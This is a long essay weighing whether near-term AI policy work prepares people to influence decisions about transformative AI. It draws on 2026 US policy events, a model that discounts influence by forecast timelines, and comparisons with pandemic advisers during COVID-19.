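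Even so, the change was limited. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on May 21 because he thought an earlier version might weaken America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly talked him out of signing (The Daily Beast, *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*). That draft allowed 90 days for review. The final order allows 30, and O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that participation is voluntary for companies. In September, Vance still preferred working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

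PPC Land points out that the order also left out the sections of Biden's order that dealt with civil rights and algorithmic discrimination. Officials had learned from Mythos that a model could break into a hospital's computers, but nothing about whether the hospital's software treated patients fairly. The specialists who had warned about unfair software gained no credibility from the reversal.

### Did earlier warnings earn anyone more trust?

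After April 2026, some people who had warned about frontier models for years got a hearing from officials, but not necessarily the greater trust they could reasonably have expected. On April 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Bessent and Wiles at the White House. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the purpose was to hear him out, work out what was nonsense and plan a way forward. This sounds as if officials treated him more like a supplier with a dangerous product than like someone whose predictions had come true.

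Collin Burns, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, fared worse. In April the Commerce Department chose him to lead the former safety institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He was out after four days, according to a letter that Representative Ro Khanna (2026) sent to the commerce secretary. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, his past employer mattered more than his expertise in a danger that officials had just begun to take seriously.

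Two weeks after the June order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Sacks, by contrast, lost little by dismissing the danger, since he still co-chairs PCAST and advises the Super Intelligence Force. He might reply that he was not wrong, since he still says Mythos is no existential threat if companies use such tools to strengthen their defences.

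Earlier work did affect what the government could do once officials were worried. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had people who knew how to test models, and CyberScoop reports that the center had worked informally with frontier companies since early in Trump's term. In May it took on early testing for Google, Microsoft and xAI. Biden's order had shown what government review might look like, and officials also looked at the British approach.

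In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone had advised advocates to prepare for this kind of moment by drafting rules that were not yet politically possible. Whittlestone expected AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to be one of the dangers that would bring it about. There is no public evidence that the White House used any particular group's draft, but it adopted in weeks an idea that would have taken much longer to develop from scratch.

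So officials seem to have been persuaded mostly because of Mythos, though the earlier advocates had helped to make a policy available. The advocates got more of what they wanted, but little more trust. That may be enough for an adviser who cares mainly about the policy, but it's discouraging for one who planned to earn officials' trust for the next, harder decision by warning early and being right.

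### Do public institutions keep credibility better than advocates?

Leicht thought that advocates should have spent the years after ChatGPT's release building and protecting public institutions instead of pushing for binding rules. AI safety institutes had attracted experts and met less opposition than regulation did. Leicht expected governments to listen to these institutes more readily than to campaigners once the dangers became more concrete.

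Britain's AI Security Institute has done roughly what Leicht hoped. A Conservative government founded it, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. It has about 100 staff and £360 million in government money, and it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing. It also keeps publishing, and released several evaluations and studies of methods in April 2026 alone.

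The UK's AI Safety Institute gave up part of its subject in February 2025, when technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also has no power to regulate, keeps much of its research private, and doesn't learn how companies train their best models. A company that disliked its findings could refuse to give it the next model.

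The American centre has had a much harder time. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing, and the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

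Outsiders have less reason to believe the centre if it can't publish findings that the White House dislikes. They also can't check its record. Some people argue that being closer to Trump could still bring the centre more money and influence, and a president may trust a report more if it comes from people who answer to the White House.

The comparison supports only part of Leicht's proposal. The American centre lasted through a change of president and two changes of name, and it was still there to test models when the administration changed its mind. Few advocacy groups could have filled that role. But the centre preserved its ability to run tests better than its independence. Other public advisers haven't survived. The Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who volunteered to advise federal agencies on science, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*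 (Riddle, 2026). The Turing Institute's public funding and many eminent researchers didn't protect it when ministers decided that it had missed the main development in its field.

In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would establish the American centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, though a president who disliked its findings could probably still replace its director.

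## Is near-term work worth the years it takes?

Someone who spends five years in near-term AI policy, starting at the end of 2026, will be ready to advise on transformative AI at the end of 2031. During that time the person does less work on transformative AI, and governments and companies may make the decisive choices before the five years are up. The person may also stop caring about the original goal.

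80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* touches on this last risk, warning that most colleagues in government won't be prioritizing AI safety, so it may be hard to keep one's work focused on it. Organizations can also change what people want. Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960), a study of five districts of the US Forest Service, found that rangers absorbed the agency's outlook so thoroughly that they mostly did what headquarters wanted without close supervision. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to people in AI policy, and it would be hard to do, because someone who leaves long-term governance after five years of studying unfair welfare software may have drifted, or may have concluded for good reasons that the software matters more.

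### Why do policy windows favour people already in place?

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: problems, proposals and politics. Problems come to officials' attention through crises, statistics and complaints. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power is interested. Politics changes with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, and someone has to connect them before it closes.

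One of Kingdon's cases began in 1970, when the Nixon administration was looking for a way to control medical costs. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, already had a proposal for groups of doctors to charge a fixed yearly fee, which would give them a reason to keep their patients healthy. Ellwood got a meeting with senior health officials, the administration took up the idea, and in 1973 Congress passed a law to support these "health maintenance organizations". An equally clever doctor who had only started thinking about costs in 1970 would not have had a proposal ready.

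Kingdon thought the people who succeed at this have some claim to a hearing, have political connections or negotiating skill, and are persistent. These take time to acquire, and a crisis leaves little of it. Twelve days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush signed an order freezing the assets of terrorist groups. 80,000 Hours gives this as an example of how fast the White House can act, and adds that most people who work there arrive with years of experience in Congress, agencies or think tanks.

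Kingdon also noticed that success in one field can open a policy window in a neighbouring one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, supporters of deregulation used many of the same arguments for trucking, which was deregulated in 1980. This is encouraging for near-term specialists, although airlines and trucking are much more alike than hiring software and superintelligence.

A prepared proposal can also be out of date by the time lawmakers are ready to act. 80,000 Hours points to the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws on it in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but by then illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. Someone who drafts a rule for today's chatbots and waits five years for a chance to pass it could have the same problem.

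### How much does preparation have to add?

A simple model shows what a person loses by delaying work on transformative AI. Suppose one person starts that work today and has 1 unit of influence over the decisive choices, whenever they come. Another spends five years on near-term policy first, has no influence over those choices during that time, and has *k* units afterwards.

If there is a 5% chance each year that governments and companies make the decisive choices, the chance that those choices are still open after five years is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The second person's expected influence is then 0.77*k*, so preparation increases expected influence only if *k* is more than 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. At 25% a year, the chance that the choices are still open falls to about 24%, and *k* has to be more than about 4.2.

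| Chance each year that the choices are made | Influence needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 1.8 times | 4.2 times | 17.8 times |

Here, *k* counts only influence over transformative AI. If a specialist becomes six times as influential on hiring software but only a third of that influence carries over to transformative AI, *k* is 2. That would be plenty at 5% a year but much too little at 25%.

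How much influence a person already has also matters. A new graduate unknown to officials might easily become four times as influential in five years, because they start with so little. A deputy minister probably couldn't, and has more to lose by waiting.

The assumption that people have no influence while they prepare is too harsh. Suppose instead that the near-term specialist's influence rises steadily from nothing in the first year to 80% of *k* in the fifth, and is *k* from then on. Then *k* has to be only about 1.2 at 5% a year and 2.2 at 25%. But the person who started on transformative AI would also become more influential with practice. If that person's influence doubles from 1 unit to 2 over the same period, the specialist needs to reach about 3.2 units at the 25% rate. Preparation then has to leave the specialist about 1.6 times as influential as five years of direct work would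 have, or less than 1.1 times at the 5% rate.

Losing interest in the goal has an effect like that of further delay. If 10% of near-term specialists lose interest each year, and people who work directly on transformative AI never do, the original factors of 1.3 and 4.2 rise to 2.2 and 7.1. Some direct workers would lose interest too, so these figures are upper limits for a 10% rate.

Near-term work can also do good in itself. Preventing wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition software, for example, helps people whatever happens later. *AI & Policy 1/3*, an essay based on experience of British policy, argues that present-day work can also directly improve decisions about transformative AI. It recommends building institutions that can adapt, such as regulators with expert staff and some independence from ministers. Its models include Britain's Climate Change Act, which sets targets for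 cutting carbon emissions without fixing the method, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has regular review conferences.

If five years of near-term work are worth 0.3 units in themselves, *k* needs to be only about 2.9 at 25% a year. At 5% it can be 0.9, so the near-term route would be worthwhile even if it left the person slightly less influential. The figure of 0.3 is invented, though, and the essay calls for an estimate of the cost-effectiveness of such work. It also raises a concern about motivated reasoning, because its author concluded that the most important area of policy was the one they knew best.

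The model's larger weakness is that it treats the decisive choices as a single event. If they are spread over 15 years, as Muehlhauser thought possible, someone who arrives in the fifth year has missed some but can still affect the rest.

### How soon might the decisive choices come?

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved up their predicted dates for advanced AI. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

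Part of Patel's evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. They concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Patel also draws on mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important problems but has shown little ability to invent new theories. That makes it less useful to mathematicians, who mainly want to understand things. But AI companies mostly want methods that work, so Patel expects persistent trial and error to be worth even more to them.

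Economists usually ask whether faster research would soon be limited by a shortage of something else. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could keep improving itself by a huge amount with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

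These forecasts are about technology, and people may make the choices that matter at a different time. If the two dates are close, the model gives some idea of how much the disagreement between the forecasts matters. Erdil's median of 2040 works out at about a 5% chance each year, assuming the same chance every year. On that figure, someone who prepares until the start of 2029 needs 1.25 times the influence to make up for the delay. On Kokotajlo's, they need more than twice the influence.

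Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more alarmed. He estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If that chance stayed the same each year, five years of preparation would have to multiply a person's influence by about 7.6 to be worth the delay. Christiano also wants AI companies to pause their work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft, so the choice he cares most about is one the companies would have to make now.

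Others see much less change in their own work, as one reader who uses AI every day in his job told Patel. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that a system like GPT-6 can't simply automate all office work, because current models still lack basic abilities to learn. That leaves open whether they can automate AI research, which is the question that matters for the date.

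Forecasts also change faster than careers do. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A two-year master's degree that seemed sensible at the start of that period could have seemed too slow by the end.

Planning for only one date would be a mistake. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. The model gives a similar result. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25% should expect about 51% of the opportunity to remain after five years, so the required factor is about 2. That is a little lower than the factor for a steady 15%, because about three quarters of the opportunity remains if the slow forecast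 is right.

### What do career advisers recommend now?

In 2017 Brundage recommended near-term work as a step toward something else without saying much about how long that step should take. Even after ChatGPT's release, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* described a lot of uncertainty about the best strategies, though also the beginnings of agreement in parts of the field. 80,000 Hours has since shifted its whole organization toward AI, which it called a bet that might not pay off.

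80,000 Hours now favours faster routes in its career advice. It generally advises against a doctorate for people who want a policy career, because it can take more than six years. If each year brings a 25% chance that it becomes too late to help, six years of study would have to make someone about 5.6 times as effective to justify the delay. Congressional offices often require only a bachelor's degree, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. 80,000 Hours also advises against starting in a junior civil service post, since promotion usually takes too long.

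Benjamin Todd went further in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, saying that people could get into policy and government roles in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. He also said that not everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, because a fresh graduate and a senior official can do very different things today. Todd was promoting a careers book at the time, and getting a job in a few months is much easier than earning a minister's trust that quickly. But if people can enter the field in a few months, they don't need to spend years working on hiring software first.

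Some recent advice leaves almost no time for preparation. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing work that won't produce results by then. Jurkovic recommends that they persuade AI companies directly or lobby California's government, and that they lobby Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* similarly tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon".

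If Jurkovic is right that timelines are short, it's too late to start a five-year apprenticeship, but people who have already served one become more valuable. California's SB 53 took about nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature, and its author had a failed bill, SB 1047, to learn from. Anyone trying to pass a stricter law in a year would badly need people who know the committees, the governor's staff and the objections that defeated SB 1047.

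### What can advisers do while governments aren't interested?

People who prepare early may spend years with an audience that doesn't want to hear about the larger problem. Whittlestone wrote about this in 2025, after Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, and suggested three courses of action.

Advisers have three options when officials or the public have limited interest in AI risks. They can try to increase that interest with better arguments and information. They can accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving goals the government already has. For example, a government that mainly wants growth may pay for AI-assisted vaccine research, which would also help against an engineered pathogen, and one that worries about foreign threats may pay for a team that tracks what new models can do. Advisers can also draft rules in advance,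 so that they are ready if an incident makes people more interested.

Near-term experience seems most useful for the second course, which requires knowing what the treasury or the health ministry already wants and which budget could pay for it. Whittlestone insists that the benefit to the other goal must be genuine, so this is different from hiding a safety policy inside a growth policy. If an official later finds that the vaccine programme was never likely to produce vaccines, the adviser will have wasted the money and lost the official's trust.

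These courses also mean that less is lost by waiting. An adviser who helps set up a monitoring team in a quiet year has already helped with the larger problem before any window opens. In 2026, for example, the White House already had people who could test frontier models. Whittlestone thinks no single person or organization could follow all three courses well, so a near-term specialist could reasonably leave the public campaigning to others.

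### Were biosecurity specialists listened to in early 2020?

COVID-19 is the best recent test of preparing and waiting, because some people had spent decades preparing for a pandemic. In some countries they became trusted advisers about as quickly as 80,000 Hours describes, but the United States is a poor example of this.

Several American specialists were already in relevant jobs and saw the danger early. Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and Richard Hatchett had worked on pandemic planning in George W. Bush's White House, where they helped make school closures and social distancing part of federal plans. In January 2020, Mecher was warning other specialists by email that the outbreak would be bad. Robert Kadlec, who had worked on biological threats for much of his career, led preparedness at the health department. In late February, he and other senior health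 officials agreed that the country would soon need social distancing and planned to tell President Trump.

On February 25, before they could meet Trump, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned publicly that disruption to daily life might be severe. Share prices fell and Trump was furious. The New York Times later reported that the planned meeting never took place. The White House recommended social distancing on March 16, almost three weeks after Messonnier's warning.

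So the specialists had knowledge, contacts and official positions, and still couldn't get a timely decision from a president who didn't want to alarm the markets. Official positions were also less secure than they sound. The National Security Council had a separate office for pandemics until 2018, when John Bolton, then national security adviser, broke it up and moved its remaining staff elsewhere.

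Anthony Fauci and Deborah Birx had more success for a while. Both were known largely for their work on HIV, and at the end of March they helped persuade Trump to extend the distancing guidelines by a month. By August, Trump was turning to Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed many of the restrictions. Fauci lost his influence with Trump within months, even though he had advised presidents since the 1980s.

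British ministers listened to specialists, who met regularly from January 2020 in a group called SAGE, but the advice was part of the problem. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans assumed influenza and paid too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading. On March 13, SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. The government ordered a lockdown ten days later. In 2025 the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month" and cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

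Taiwan and South Korea are much better examples of preparation that helped. When COVID-19 emerged, Taiwan's vice president was Chen Chien-jen, an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. Officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and Taiwan had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. In South Korea, Jeong Eun-kyeong had helped run the response to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 38 people there. The government disciplined her over that response but later put her in charge of its disease control agency. In late January 2020 the agency asked companies to develop a test, and regulators approved the first one about a week later.

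Even in China, where local authorities had reprimanded doctors for discussing the outbreak, officials turned to Zhong Nanshan, a lung doctor who had become famous during SARS. On January 20, he confirmed that the virus was passing between people. The government locked down Wuhan three days later.

In these places, people built up knowledge and standing by working on a smaller problem, then used them on a much larger one. But the smaller problem was another coronavirus, so their expertise only had to carry over to a similar problem. SARS and MERS had also changed laws, laboratories and public attitudes, and Taiwan is an island that could close its borders fairly easily. We can't tell how much of the result was due to any adviser.

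New Zealand got a similar result with less direct experience. Its pandemic plan was also written for influenza, but the epidemiologist Michael Baker, who sat on a government advisory group, argued for eliminating the virus instead of slowing it. The government adopted that goal, and the virus had killed 25 people by the end of the year. Baker seems to have noticed that a method made for one disease didn't suit another, which British advisers were too slow to notice.

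Sweden's specialists perhaps had more influence than any other country's. The government largely followed its Public Health Agency and the state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, who had worked on Ebola and swine flu. Sweden's official commission later supported the decision to avoid a general lockdown, but said that the country should have acted earlier and more firmly, and that the government had relied too heavily on one agency. Tegnell's record had given him a lot of credibility, but it did not settle whether his advice was right.

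For someone planning a career in AI, an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face is probably the closest equivalent to SARS or MERS, so investigating one should be better preparation than auditing hiring software. South Korea had less than five years between MERS and COVID-19. On Kokotajlo's forecast, people who spent the autumn of 2026 investigating the break-in will more likely than not have about half that time.
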